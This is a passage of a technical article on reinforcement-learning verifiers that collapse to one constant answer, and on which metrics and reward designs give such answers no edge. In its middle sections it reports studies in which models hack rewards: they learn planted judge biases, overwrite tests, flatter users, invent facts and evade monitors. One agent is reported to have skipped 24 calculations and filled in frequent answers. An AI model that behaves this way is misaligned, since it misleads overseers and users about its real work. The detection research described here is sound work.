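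A confusion matrix contains the same information in more detail. It has one row for each true label and one column for each answer, and each cell counts how often that combination occurs. After a collapse, nearly all the counts are in one column. If a policy answers at random, the counts spread over several columns, but every row has the same proportions. The answers depend on the true label only if the proportions differ between rows.

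A small batch of tasks gives only a noisy estimate of how well a verifier separates correct solutions from incorrect ones. The verifier answers "correct" on 65% of correct solutions and 35% of incorrect ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. In a batch of 50 tasks, the standard error of that gap is about 15 points, so a working verifier could easily look useless for a training step or two. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error is about 3 points. Designers can pool results from several training steps or, better, use a fixed held-out set.

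The topic policy also passes this test. Its recalls add up to 133%, slightly more than the verifier's, even though it doesn't use the solutions. Its answers correlate with the true label only because correct solutions are more common in algebra. To catch it, the designer has to make a separate confusion matrix for each topic, which shows every algebra answer in the "correct" column and every geometry answer in the "incorrect" column. The same check is worth repeating for anything else that might predict the label, such as the solution's length, its source or the problem's difficulty. The designer could have discovered this problem before training by running the baseline without the decisive input, since a model trained on the problem statements alone could reach the topic policy's 0.72.

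### Shifted base rates and zero-variance groups

A held-out set with a different base rate gives another view of the same recalls. If a share π of the solutions are correct, accuracy is

π · (recall on correct solutions) + (1 − π) · (recall on incorrect solutions).

When the designer changes π from 0.7 to 0.3, the accuracy of a policy that always answers "correct" drops from 0.70 to 0.30, while the verifier's stays at 0.65. The accuracies published in *STEPWISER* imply a similar contrast at the same two base rates, with the checker trained on unbalanced data falling from 75% to 50% and the one trained on balanced data falling from 63% to 61%. A large fall shows that a model favors one answer, but not that it lacks skill, since the checker trained on unbalanced data still caught some errors. The topic policy's accuracy falls only to 0.61 if the new set keeps the same mix of topics within each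 class. On a set where half the solutions in each topic are correct, its accuracy is 0.50.

The share of zero-variance groups reveals some of these policies but not others. With groups of eight rollouts, all of the constant policy's and topic policy's groups have zero variance, compared with only about 6% of the random policy's. The verifier's share would be about 3% if its errors were independent across rollouts, so this check barely distinguishes it from random guessing. The check works better when the designer splits the all-right and all-wrong groups by true label, because after a collapse each kind has only one true label.

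Zero reward variance at the start of training suggests a problem with the environment. Zhang and colleagues describe an old GRPO run on ComtradeBench's original grader in which rewards had almost no variance and the model scored at the ceiling from the beginning. They take this as further evidence that the reward contained little information about the model's ability.

Some policies give a constant answer only on inputs that are too difficult or laborious for them. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which agents answer 51 questions by querying patient records. One agent, Claude Opus 5 running in the coding tool Claude Code, answered 48 correctly when the questions were split into five tasks, but only 27 when they came in a single task. According to its action log, it skipped 24 calculations in the single task and filled in the most frequent answers from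 the training examples. That left 27 questions, the same as its number of correct answers, so the filler may have earned nothing. It would have earned something if those values had been more common in the answer key. Listing the most repeated answers would help find such cases, and reading the agent's actions can confirm them.

### Finding the onset in training logs

Recall and confusion matrices require an answer key. Rubric-based reinforcement learning has no key, and a learned judge scores open-ended responses against written criteria. The constant answer may then be a stock phrase that the judge happens to score highly. If the score rises, it's hard to tell whether the responses have improved or the model has learned to use such a phrase.

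In June 2026, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CHERRL, an environment that makes the difference visible by planting a known bias in the judge. The training reward is

clean score + α · b,

where the clean score comes from an ordinary judge and b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The features were specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. The main experiments used α = 0.5. Because the researchers log the two parts separately, they can see when the model begins to earn the bonus without improving its answers.

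The study trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. Six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset led to reward hacking. The study defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which two smoothed quantities both pass their thresholds: the gap between the training reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring responses containing the planted feature. It calculated the onset with 12 pairs of thresholds, used the most common result as the reference and reported the full range.

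Hacking began at steps ranging from 68 to 478. The researchers link the timing to how often the feature occurred in good responses during the first 60 steps. Self-praise was more common in poor responses than in good ones, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it on either dataset. Blessing phrases on health questions were no more common in poor responses than in good ones, and hacking began at step 68. This pattern rests on six runs, but it suggests that a designer who suspects a particular phrase can gauge the risk by measuring early on whether it already appears in successful responses.

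There is little time to respond after the onset. In five of the six runs, use of the feature grew by at least 40% within 100 steps of it. The exception was the format bias, which the model also had the most trouble producing when instructed to.

The researchers then tested whether detectors could find the onset from logs that contained only the step, prompt, response, visible score and criteria. Their own detector, RHDA, is a language-model agent that compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, counts how often it occurs and narrows down the step where it began to rise sharply. They compared it with Claude Code and with monitors that read each response and its reasoning separately.

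| Detector | Total error, in steps | Total distance outside the reference ranges | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 of 6 |
| RHDA with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 | 167 | 20 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, best of four models | 198 | 80 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, worst of four models | 420 | 329 | 0 of 6 |
| Separate-response monitor | 217 on three runs | 172 | 3 of 6 |
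| Separate-response monitor with scores | 300 on three runs | 255 | 3 of 6 |

RHDA was off by 20 steps per run on average with its better model. Most of its total error came from the format run, where the hacking developed so gradually that the reference range spans 142 steps. The monitors that read responses separately missed half the runs, and access to the scores didn't help them. This makes sense for stock phrases, because self-praise is unremarkable in a single response and only looks like a problem when nearly all responses contain it.

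These results are limited because each run had one planted bias, whereas real judges have several at once, and nearly all the analysis used a single small model. The comparison doesn't measure how often RHDA would raise a false alarm on a clean run, because all six of its runs contained hacking. The reference onsets also depend on thresholds the researchers chose.

### Detectors that read one transcript

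*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues), a benchmark released in October 2026, tests how well ordinary language models detect reward hacking without special training. It combines material from eleven public datasets into 92,761 rows with common labels. The main test uses 5,021 cases from six of those datasets. Each case consists of a task and one response or sequence of actions, and six models estimated the probability that it was reward hacking.

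The best of these detectors, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached an AUROC of 0.962. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random hacking case a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. Qwen's accuracy was 93.1%, and it wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had almost the same AUROC (0.960) and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean cases, while GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3%.

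The models performed worse on agent transcripts. For the four strongest models with complete results, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on the two datasets of long tool-using transcripts than on the others, and the share of hacking cases they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. These datasets also differ in length, task and labelling method, so the use of tools may not be the cause. Changes to the input had inconsistent effects. Removing the model's reasoning from the transcript raised the AUROC of one small detector from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered that of Qwen Flash from 0.977 to 0.950.

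The base rate of hacks also affects how much a detector's flags can be trusted. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 rollouts in a training run are hacks. For every 1,000 rollouts, a detector that flags 3.5% of clean ones would raise about 35 false alarms and catch at most 10 hacks. A single flag would then be weak evidence of a hack, though a sudden rise in the number of flags could still be useful.

A more basic limitation is that the benchmark's categories don't include a model that gives every input the same label. They include hard-coded solutions, padding and tampering with rewards, all of which can leave evidence in a single transcript. A detector that reads one transcript could flag an analysis that never engages with the solution, but it can't detect that the last thousand verdicts were identical. Counting the verdicts would show that with much less computation.

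### Responding to an alarm

The designer can repair the environment so that it no longer rewards the behaviour, or keep the environment and penalise the behaviour. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, argues for repair first in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*. Auriel W's rule of thumb, based on experience rather than measurement, is that if more than 5% of episodes fail because of the environment, the problem is the environment rather than the model. In one of the post's examples, a customer-support agent earns its reward when a ticket's status changes to "resolved". The agent learns to click "resolve" whether or not the customer still has the problem, which is a constant answer that the grader always rewards.

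The trivial baselines help identify the source of the problem. If the trained model scores about the same as a constant answer, and that constant answer scores higher than the model did before training, then the environment rewarded the model for no longer attempting the task. In that case, a penalty would address the constant answers without fixing the reward that led to them.

Balancing the environment's labels may not be enough to correct a policy that has already collapsed, so it is usually safer to resume training from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. Estimating when the collapse began helps the designer choose that checkpoint, since a late estimate could lead them to restart from a model that is already drifting.

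Sometimes a reward can't be fully fixed, particularly when it comes from a learned judge. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, an ICML 2026 paper, examined the effects of using a monitor's verdicts in training. In its three environments, Qwen3-4B learned to hack the reward by overwriting tests in a coding task, flattering users in medical chats and inventing facts in biographies.

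In the coding environment, models learned to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in them. They evaded both model-based judges and probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Monitors that revealed more information through the reward suppressed hacking more strongly, but models also evaded them more often. Adding easier problems could reduce hacking, perhaps because models could then earn reward sooner through real skill.

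The researchers used these findings to design better monitors for the other two environments. Hacking rates there, which had ranged from 70% to 100% across random seeds, fell to 0%. So carefully chosen penalties can work. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and none of the three hacks was a constant label.

A policy that gives constant labels could easily evade a monitor that affects its reward. For example, a designer might penalise the verifier whenever its share of "correct" answers strays from 70%. A policy that always answers "correct" could satisfy the monitor by answering at random in the right proportions, which would lower its accuracy from 0.70 to 0.58. Or it could learn the topic rule, which satisfies the monitor completely and raises accuracy to 0.72. Either way, the monitor would stop flagging the model even though it still wasn't reading the solutions. A penalty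 based on recall within each topic would be harder to satisfy without skill, but adding one effectively means writing a better reward. Whatever the reward includes, the designer should keep at least one check out of it, because training gives the model no direct incentive to satisfy a measurement that never affects its score.

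## Which metrics give a constant answer no advantage?

In July 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day from March to May, he had predicted whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured a tornado. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results as follows.

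| Forecast | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times, or 96.6% of the time. In August a correspondent who signed as "G." wrote to *Science* that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still be right 95% of the time (quoted in Ebert and Milne, 2022, *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*). In September the geologist G. K. Gilbert calculated from Finley's data that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time.

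Finley's forecasts still contained information. If he had issued his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 1.8 would have come true (100 × 51/2,803). Instead, 28 did, about 15 times as many.

The logician C. S. Peirce replied in November with *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, a two-page paper in *Science*. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made a share i of the predictions and that a random guesser had made the rest, and he took i as the measure of success. Suppose the guesser predicts a tornado with probability g. Together, the two predict one on a share i + (1 − i)g of the occasions with a tornado and on (1 − i)g of the occasions without. Subtracting the second share from the first leaves i:

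i = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

Both fractions are 0 if a forecaster never predicts a tornado and 1 if the forecaster always predicts one, so i is 0 either way. Statisticians also call Peirce's score Youden's J. With two classes, it equals the sum of the two recalls minus 1, so it expresses the previous section's test for input-blind policies as a score.

Gilbert and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed alternatives to Peirce's measure. Gilbert took the correct tornado forecasts as a share of all occasions when Finley forecast or observed a tornado, subtracted the number of correct forecasts expected by chance from both the numerator and the denominator, and got 0.216. Doolittle proposed the square of what is now called the Matthews coefficient, which gives 0.142. In 1888 he also corrected accuracy for chance and got 0.355. He did not claim that this last number had scientific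 value, but later researchers reinvented the measure as the Heidke skill score, whose two-class form is the same as Cohen's kappa.

A constant forecast earns no credit under any of these measures. Each has ad − bc, or its square, in the numerator, where a and d are the two counts of correct forecasts in the table and b and c are the two counts of wrong ones. A constant forecast leaves one row of the table empty, so ad − bc is zero. The Peirce, Gilbert and 1888 Doolittle scores are therefore zero. Doolittle's earlier measure is undefined, because it also divides by the total of the empty row, which gives 0/0. The measures scale ad − bc differently, so Finley's scores range from 0.142 to 0.523.

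### Equitability

In 1992, the meteorologists Gandin and Murphy turned this property into a requirement. Constant forecasts, and forecasts chosen at random, should all receive the same level of skill. Taggart and Loveday state the requirement formally. Let G be the distribution of outcomes and S(x, y) the score for forecasting x when y happens. S is equitable with respect to G if there is a constant c such that

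E_G[S(x, Y)] = c for every possible forecast x.

The left-hand side is the expected score of a constant answer from the first section. A random guesser also earns c on average.

The definition includes G because a score can be equitable at one set of base rates and not at another. Accuracy is equitable at 50:50, and Peirce's score has to use the actual base rates as weights. Gandin and Murphy found that when there are only two outcomes, Peirce's score and its equivalents are the only equitable scores. Two scores are equivalent if one equals the other times a constant, plus a term that depends only on the outcome. Such changes can't affect which forecast is best.

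Gandin and Murphy also required the score to be a weighted sum of the counts in the table, a requirement that Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) separate from the first in *Equitability revisited*. Such a sum is a total of points awarded item by item, which is the form a training reward has to take. Measures with the policy's own answer rates in the denominator don't have this form, and they can behave oddly on small samples. Gilbert's measure later became known as the "equitable threat score", but the subtitle of *Equitability revisited* states that it isn't equitable. For example, suppose a forecaster tosses a coin for each of two occasions, one with a tornado and one without. Under Gilbert's measure, the four equally likely results score 1, 0, 0 and −1/3, for an average of 1/6, while both constant forecasts score 0. Peirce's score averages 0 for the coin tosses and both constant forecasts.

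### Common metrics on the 700/300 example

The table below shows the usual metrics for the earlier test of 1,000 solutions, of which 700 are correct. The verifier is right on 65% of the correct solutions and 65% of the incorrect ones.

| Metric | Always "correct" | Always "incorrect" | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| F1, with "correct" as the positive class | 0.82 | 0 | 0.72 |
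| F1, with "incorrect" as the positive class | 0 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Youden's J (Peirce's score) | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Matthews coefficient | undefined | undefined | 0.28 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls, and with two classes, J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. Kappa is (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance), where "chance" is the accuracy expected if the policy gave its answers in the same proportions but independently of the labels. For the verifier, chance is 0.56 × 0.7 + 0.44 × 0.3 = 0.524. The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between answer and label. A constant answer has no variance, so the formula becomes 0/0. Software often returns 0, which is sensible, but it helps to check the convention when comparing results.

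F1 is the surprising row, because researchers often choose it precisely when their classes are unbalanced. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall. A policy that always gives the positive answer has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate π of the positive class, so

F1 = 2 · π · 1 / (π + 1) = 2π/(1 + π).

This is larger than π for any π below 1. At π = 0.7 it is 0.82, so the constant answer scores 10 points higher than the verifier on F1, compared with 5 points higher on accuracy. If the policy instead answers positive at random with probability s, its F1 on a large test set is 2πs/(π + s). This rises with s, so always answering positive gives the highest F1 a policy can get without reading its input.

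Making the rare class the positive one lowers the floor to 0.46 but doesn't remove it. Ebert and Milne trace the problem to F1's omission of correct negatives. Because of this omission, F1 doesn't correct for chance, and a random forecaster's score changes from one test set to the next. F1 is a reasonable choice when nobody can count the correct negatives, as in a search through an unlimited number of documents.

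Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes. Both constant answers score below 0.5 here, but a policy that answers "correct" at random 70% of the time scores 0.50. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero shows that, whatever the base rate, the best input-blind policy under two-class macro-F1 is to guess at that rate. The first section's argument that random guessing can't raise the floor doesn't apply, because macro-F1 doesn't award points item by item. The trivial baselines should therefore include a random guesser wherever macro-F1 is the metric.

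Any of these metrics can be undefined on a badly composed test set. Balanced accuracy and J require at least one item from every class, since recall is 0/0 for a class with no members. Precision is undefined for a policy that never gives the positive answer, such as "always incorrect" in the second row, but F1 calculated from counts is still 0. Kappa is undefined when every item has the same label and the policy always gives that label.

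### Proof judges with almost perfect recall

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) show in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* that a single F1 value can be hard to interpret. They used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to judge 204 competition proofs, few of which were correct. With one general-purpose prompt, the model accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18.3% of the proofs it accepted were correct, which gave an F1 of 0.309.

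If 18.3% of the proofs were correct, always answering "correct" would get exactly this F1, and J would be close to 0. If only 10% were correct, the same precision and recall would mean the judge had rejected about half of the bad proofs, and J would be about 0.50. So a reader who has only the F1 can't tell a useless judge from a moderately useful one. Adding either the base rate or the recall on incorrect proofs would make the difference clear.

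The researchers then trained the judge with GRPO, rewarding it when its verdict matched a human label. With a prompt designed for proofs, its F1 on the same test rose from 0.372 to 0.688. They also tested it on problems with numerical answers, using equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, so a judge that always answered "correct" would have 50% precision. The trained judge's precision barely changed, from 60.4% to 62.6%, while its recall fell from 67.4% to 17.2%.

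J can be calculated from precision and recall on a balanced set, and it fell from roughly 0.23 before training to 0.07 after. By that measure, the judge became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, though its precision stayed steady and so did not show the decline. The comparison is a little unfair to the judge, since a solution can reach the right number by an argument that deserves rejection. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly learned to detect missing justifications and apply a stricter threshold.

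### From metric to reward

Balanced accuracy converts directly into a reward. With K classes and a base rate π_y for class y, the model earns

r = 1/(K · π_y) if its answer matches the label y, and 0 otherwise.

A policy that always gives the answer a is right on a share π_a of the tasks and earns 1/(K · π_a) for each of those, so its expected reward is 1/K whatever a is. A perfect policy earns 1 on average. In the 700/300 example, a right verdict earns 0.714 on a correct solution and 1.667 on an incorrect one. Both constant answers average 0.50, and the verifier averages 0.65. With two classes, doubling each item's reward and subtracting 1 gives values that average to Peirce's score.

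The disadvantage is that the reward is noisy. A policy that always gives the answer a has a reward variance of (1 − π_a)/(K² · π_a), which grows without limit as the class becomes rarer. Suppose there are two classes, and 1% of tasks belong to the rare one. A right answer gets a reward of 50 on a rare task and 0.505 on any other. If a perfect policy is scored on batches of 100 tasks, about 37% of batches contain no rare task and have an average reward of 0.505. Another 37% contain one and average 1.0, and batches with two average about 1.5. The policy is the same in every batch, so changes in the reward curve would mostly reflect how many rare tasks were sampled.

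Evaluations have the same problem. Finley's hit rate is based on only 51 tornadoes, so its standard error is about 7 percentage points, while his false alarm rate is based on 2,752 cases and is nearly exact. Almost all the uncertainty in Peirce's score of 0.523 therefore comes from the rare class, and adding more cases without tornadoes to the test would hardly reduce it.

The weights also have to match the tasks that the model trains on. If a designer computes them for a 70:30 mixture and a filter then changes the mixture to 50:50, always answering "incorrect" earns 0.83 and always answering "correct" earns 0.36, so the reward now favors the label that was rarer in the original mixture. Any step that drops tasks, including skipping zero-variance groups, can cause such a shift if it removes one label more often than the other.

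Equitability protects only against policies that ignore the whole input. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that labels a proof "incorrect" if the problem contains the word "triangle", "correct" if the text contains a row of three hyphens, and "incorrect" otherwise. Its accuracy on one set of human-graded proofs was 65.1%, higher than GPT-4.1's. The models that wrote the proofs often failed at geometry, and the better models often separated sections with hyphens. An equitable score doesn't rule out such a policy, because the policy's answers correlate with the labels. In the running example, the policy that answers by topic has a J of 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the verifier.

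Computing the weights separately for each topic removes that advantage. Among the 700 algebra solutions, 80% are correct, so an accurate "correct" verdict earns 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625, and the topic policy averages 0.50 on algebra. It also averages 0.50 on geometry, while a verifier with 65% recall for both labels in each topic still averages 0.65. But the designer has to know which feature to split on, and each split leaves fewer examples for estimating the base rates.

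### Why GRPO can cancel the weights

An inverse-base-rate reward may have no effect on the balance between tasks in standard group-relative training. This claim is derived from the GRPO formula, not from experiments.

All the rollouts in a group attempt the same task, so they share one label and one weight. Call the weight c. Multiplying every reward in the group by c multiplies the group's average by c and its standard deviation by c as well. The advantage of rollout i is then

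(c·r_i − c·r̄)/(c·σ) = (r_i − r̄)/σ,

where r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the original rewards. The weight has disappeared, apart from a trace left by the tiny constant that implementations usually add to σ to avoid dividing by zero.

For example, suppose that two of eight rollouts correctly label a bad solution "incorrect".

| | Advantage of a right rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
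|---|---|---|
| Reward 1, divided by σ | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Reward 1.667, divided by σ | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Reward 1, average subtracted only | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Reward 1.667, average subtracted only | +1.25 | −0.42 |

In the two-answer model from the second section, the weights remove the drift towards the common answer if the trainer subtracts only the average. If the trainer also divides by σ, the drift for very large groups is still (2π − 1) · √(s(1 − s)), the same as without weights.

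If a designer adds the weights but leaves the division in place, the policy would still collapse, and the collapse would be harder to notice from the reward curve. Every input-blind policy earns 0.5 under the weighted reward, so the logged reward stays at 0.5 while the policy moves from a coin flip to always answering "correct". With a plain accuracy reward, the curve would have risen towards 0.7, the known floor.

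Penalising wrong answers more heavily on rare tasks doesn't help either. As long as each task has only two possible rewards, with the higher one for the right answer, subtracting the average and dividing by σ produces the same advantages whatever the two numbers are. If the reward also includes a term that the penalty weight doesn't multiply, such as a formatting bonus, the weight changes how much the verdict counts relative to the format within a group, but it still doesn't make the rare task count for more than the common one.

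The trainer can keep the weights by dropping the division, as Dr. GRPO does, by dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch, or by computing the normal advantage first and then multiplying it by 1/(K · π_y). Each of these brings the noise back. With a 1% class, the weight raises the advantage of the only correct rollout in a group of eight on a rare task from about 2.6 to 132. Designers can instead resample the tasks so that the labels are equally common, which needs no weights and works with the division in place.

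Like balanced labels, working weights only bring the drift to zero, so they don't pull back a policy that has already collapsed.

### What equitability costs

To rate all constant answers equally, an equitable score has to penalize some errors more than others. Taggart and Loveday start with scores for yes-or-no events that penalize a miss by α and a false alarm by 1 − α. They prove that such a score is equitable only if α equals the probability that the event doesn't happen. For Finley's data, this makes missing a tornado 54 times as bad as a false alarm. In the solution-checking example, passing a bad solution is 2.33 times as bad as rejecting a good one. These ratios depend only on the base rates and don't account for how much each error harms a user.

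The best answer therefore depends on the base rate as well as the evidence. Suppose a verifier assigns probability q to a solution being incorrect, and the base rate of incorrect solutions is π. Answering "incorrect" earns an expected q/(2π), and answering "correct" earns an expected (1 − q)/(2(1 − π)), so "incorrect" is the better answer whenever q is greater than π. A solution with a 40% chance of being wrong should be labeled "incorrect" in a set where 30% are wrong and "correct" in a set where half are wrong. A model trained on both sets, each with its own class weights, would have to infer which set a task came from to choose the best label.

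Taggart and Loveday show how large this effect can be with a thought experiment about rain. A weather system crosses nine places, and the forecaster gives each the same 65% chance of rain, median of 2.5 mm and 2.5% chance of more than 10 mm. The places differ only in how often it normally rains, from 10% to 90% of the time. Under an equitable score, the best single forecast is 11.6 mm at the driest place and 0 mm at the wettest, whereas a forecast of the median would be 2.5 mm everywhere. Under SEEPS, an equitable score that forecasters use to evaluate rain predictions from both physical and machine-learning models, the best category to forecast is likewise "heavy" at the drier places and "dry" at the wetter ones.

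Taggart and Loveday also dispute the idea behind the requirement. Researchers often describe equitable scores as giving all "unskilful" forecasts the same value. Taggart and Loveday reply that constant forecasts have no *discrimination*, meaning they don't separate one case from another, but that skill also includes calibration, and some constant forecasts are better calibrated than others. For example, always stating a 2% chance of a tornado in Finley's districts gives the public useful information, while always stating 90% misleads it. They suggest comparing a forecaster with the best constant forecast for the purpose at hand, which is close to reporting a floor score.

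Equitable scores also do not ensure that a policy gives each answer as often as it appears in the key, though some meteorologists have claimed that they do. In a second experiment, with three equally common categories and an ideal forecaster, the best forecasts used the middle category too rarely under an equitable score and too often under an ordinary score that favours the median. Both errors were largest when the evidence was weak.

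Ebert and Milne disagree when events are rare and severe, such as avalanches and tornadoes. They argue that among published skill scores only Peirce's meets their conditions. One condition is that a score must credit only success beyond chance. Another, which goes back to a critic of Doolittle in 1884, is that it should measure how many of the events the forecaster caught, without mixing in how many warnings came true. They point out that a missed avalanche usually does far more harm than a false alarm, so a score that favours "no avalanche" gives that answer an unearned advantage and also encourages the more harmful error.

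The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ebert and Milne consider events for which heavy penalties on misses are plausible anyway. Taggart and Loveday object to treating equitability as desirable in general, when nobody has decided what the forecast is for. An equitable metric is well suited to detecting a constant-answer policy because it measures discrimination well, which is the relevant quality for that task. Taggart and Loveday's objection is strong when the metric is used to choose the answers a deployed model should give.

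### Proper scoring rules

If a policy outputs probabilities, designers usually want a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster can't improve its expected score by reporting anything other than its true belief. A rule is strictly proper if reporting anything else lowers the expected score.

No scoring rule can be both strictly proper and equitable. Suppose a forecaster knows only the base rate, say that 30% of solutions are incorrect. A strictly proper rule must give "30%" a better expected score than any other constant forecast, but an equitable rule must give all constant forecasts the same expected score. The squared-error rule, for instance, is strictly proper. Its expected penalty is 0.21 for always stating 30%, 0.30 for always stating 0% and 0.70 for always stating 100%, so it favours the constant answer that is honest for a forecaster with no further evidence.

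Earlier work had shown that for two outcomes no sufficiently smooth scoring rule could be both equitable and even weakly proper. Taggart and Loveday found a rule with both properties by giving up smoothness. Here p is the base rate of the event and r is the probability the forecaster states. The penalty is p when r is above p and the event doesn't happen, 1 − p when r is at or below p and the event does happen, and 0 otherwise. Every constant forecast therefore has the same expected penalty, p(1 − p).

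The rule achieves this because, for a given outcome, the penalty depends only on whether the stated probability is above p. With p = 0.3 and a true belief of 0.44, stating 0.31, 0.44 or 0.99 gives the same expected penalty of 0.168, while stating 0.3 or less gives 0.308. A model could therefore earn the best possible score while stating unreliable probabilities. The rule suits a test of whether a model can separate cases, but training a model to report its confidence calls for a strictly proper rule.

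Equitable rules that aren't proper can do more harm. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology issues seasonal forecasts as probabilities for three equally common categories, and researchers once proposed scoring them by averaging an equitable score over the stated probabilities. The resulting score is equitable, but it consistently rewards overconfidence. For example, a forecaster who believes the chances are 5%, 65% and 30% would get the best expected score by assigning 100% to the third category.

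### When to use accuracy or costs

Accuracy is the right metric when every error does equal harm and the test has the same base rates as real use. If each wrong label on the 1,000 solutions leads to one complaint, always answering "correct" produces 300 complaints and the verifier produces 350. The constant answer is then better, and a metric that didn't show this would mislead the buyer. When the labels are equally common, accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same.

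If errors have different costs that someone can estimate, the score should use those costs. Murphy notes that Peirce's 1884 paper also gave an expression for the average profit per prediction, possibly the first analysis of what weather forecasts are worth. If a miss costs m and a false alarm costs f, then on Finley's data never forecasting a tornado costs 51m, always forecasting one costs 2,752f, and Finley's own forecasts cost 23m + 72f. His forecasts therefore cost less than either constant answer whenever a miss costs between about 2.6 and 117 times as much as a false alarm. Accuracy uses a ratio of 1, which is outside that range, and Peirce's score uses 54, which is well inside it.

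The verifier's range is much narrower. It beats both constant answers only if passing a bad solution is between 1.26 and 4.33 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. At a ratio of 10, always answering "incorrect" would give a total loss of 700 units, compared with 1,295 for the verifier. The verifier's J of 0.30 correctly shows that it can partly tell good solutions from bad ones, but not well enough to be useful at that ratio. Reporting the range of ratios alongside J would give a potential user more information than accuracy or J alone, and calculating it takes only the four counts in the confusion matrix.

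The same costs can go into the reward, but the designer should then recompute the floor, because a cost-weighted reward generally favours one constant answer again. In standard GRPO, the division also cancels a higher reward for catching bad solutions, just as it cancels an inverse base rate. If training does keep the costs, they determine how much evidence the model needs before it answers "incorrect". Users with different costs can change that threshold later if the model outputs a reliable probability, but not if it outputs only a label.

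## How can the tasks and the reward stop one answer from winning?

The simplest remedy is to train on equal numbers of each label. Standard GRPO can cancel class weights in the reward, but it can't undo this balancing.

Xiong and colleagues balanced the data for their step checker by discarding examples from the larger class until the two classes were equal. When 70.2% of the labels are "correct", this keeps 596 of every 1,000 labelled steps. The discarded labels can take a lot of computing time to produce, since labelling steps with the larger of their two models took about 14 days on eight GPUs. A designer who wants to keep every label could instead show the checker each faulty step about 2.4 times as often as each correct one.

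To measure the effect, they trained checkers based on Qwen2.5-7B with and without balancing under three labelling rules. Without balancing, the average ProcessBench score fell from 53.8 to 40.0 under the lenient rule described in the first section. Under the two rules that account for how a step changes the solver's chance of success, it fell from 61.9 to 49.4 and from 60.5 to 47.9. ProcessBench takes the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on solutions with right and wrong final answers, so a checker that always answers "correct" would score 0. The table breaks down the last comparison by problem set.

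| Problem set | Wrong final answers: balanced | Wrong final answers: unbalanced | Right final answers: balanced | Right final answers: unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.5% | 42.5% | 80.0% | 95.5% |
| MATH | 62.6% | 41.6% | 72.6% | 80.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.2% | 29.8% | 48.2% | 65.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 49.4% | 29.4% | 50.2% | 49.6% |

The checker trained on unbalanced data missed more errors on all four sets. It accepted more good solutions on the first three, but not on Omni-MATH. Another checker, trained on balanced data but without a written analysis before its verdict, also averaged 47.9. On GSM8K, this second checker scored 45.5% on wrong answers and 82.5% on right ones, so it had become worse at finding errors without becoming much more likely to answer "correct". The average alone would not distinguish these two failures.

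Balanced labels also don't prevent zero-variance groups, in which every rollout earns the same reward. In early experiments, the checker's four rollouts on a task often ended in the same verdict, and progress stopped after about 200 steps. The researchers then raised the limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability, which kept the verdicts more varied.

The Mirror-Verifier of Yang and colleagues had the opposite imbalance. About 75% of the solutions in its unbalanced data were wrong, so always answering "False" would have earned an average reward of about 0.75, and the verifier came to label nearly everything "False". Sampling right and wrong solutions at a ratio of 1:1 solved the problem. In a balanced run with a 7-billion-parameter model, both the reward and F1 rose gradually.

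The paper gives no scores for the collapsed verifier, so the benefit of balancing is hard to quantify. Still, using a balanced verifier to choose among 16 solutions raised overall accuracy from 55.7% under majority voting to 58.2% with the 1.5-billion-parameter models, and from 61.8% to 63.0% with the 7-billion-parameter ones. Before reinforcement learning, the same verifiers reached 55.5% and 62.2%.

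Their training settings also omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation and use 16 rollouts per task for the verifier. If the collapsed run used these settings, it supports the earlier calculation that neither removing the division nor enlarging the group reverses the pull of unbalanced labels.

### Paired items

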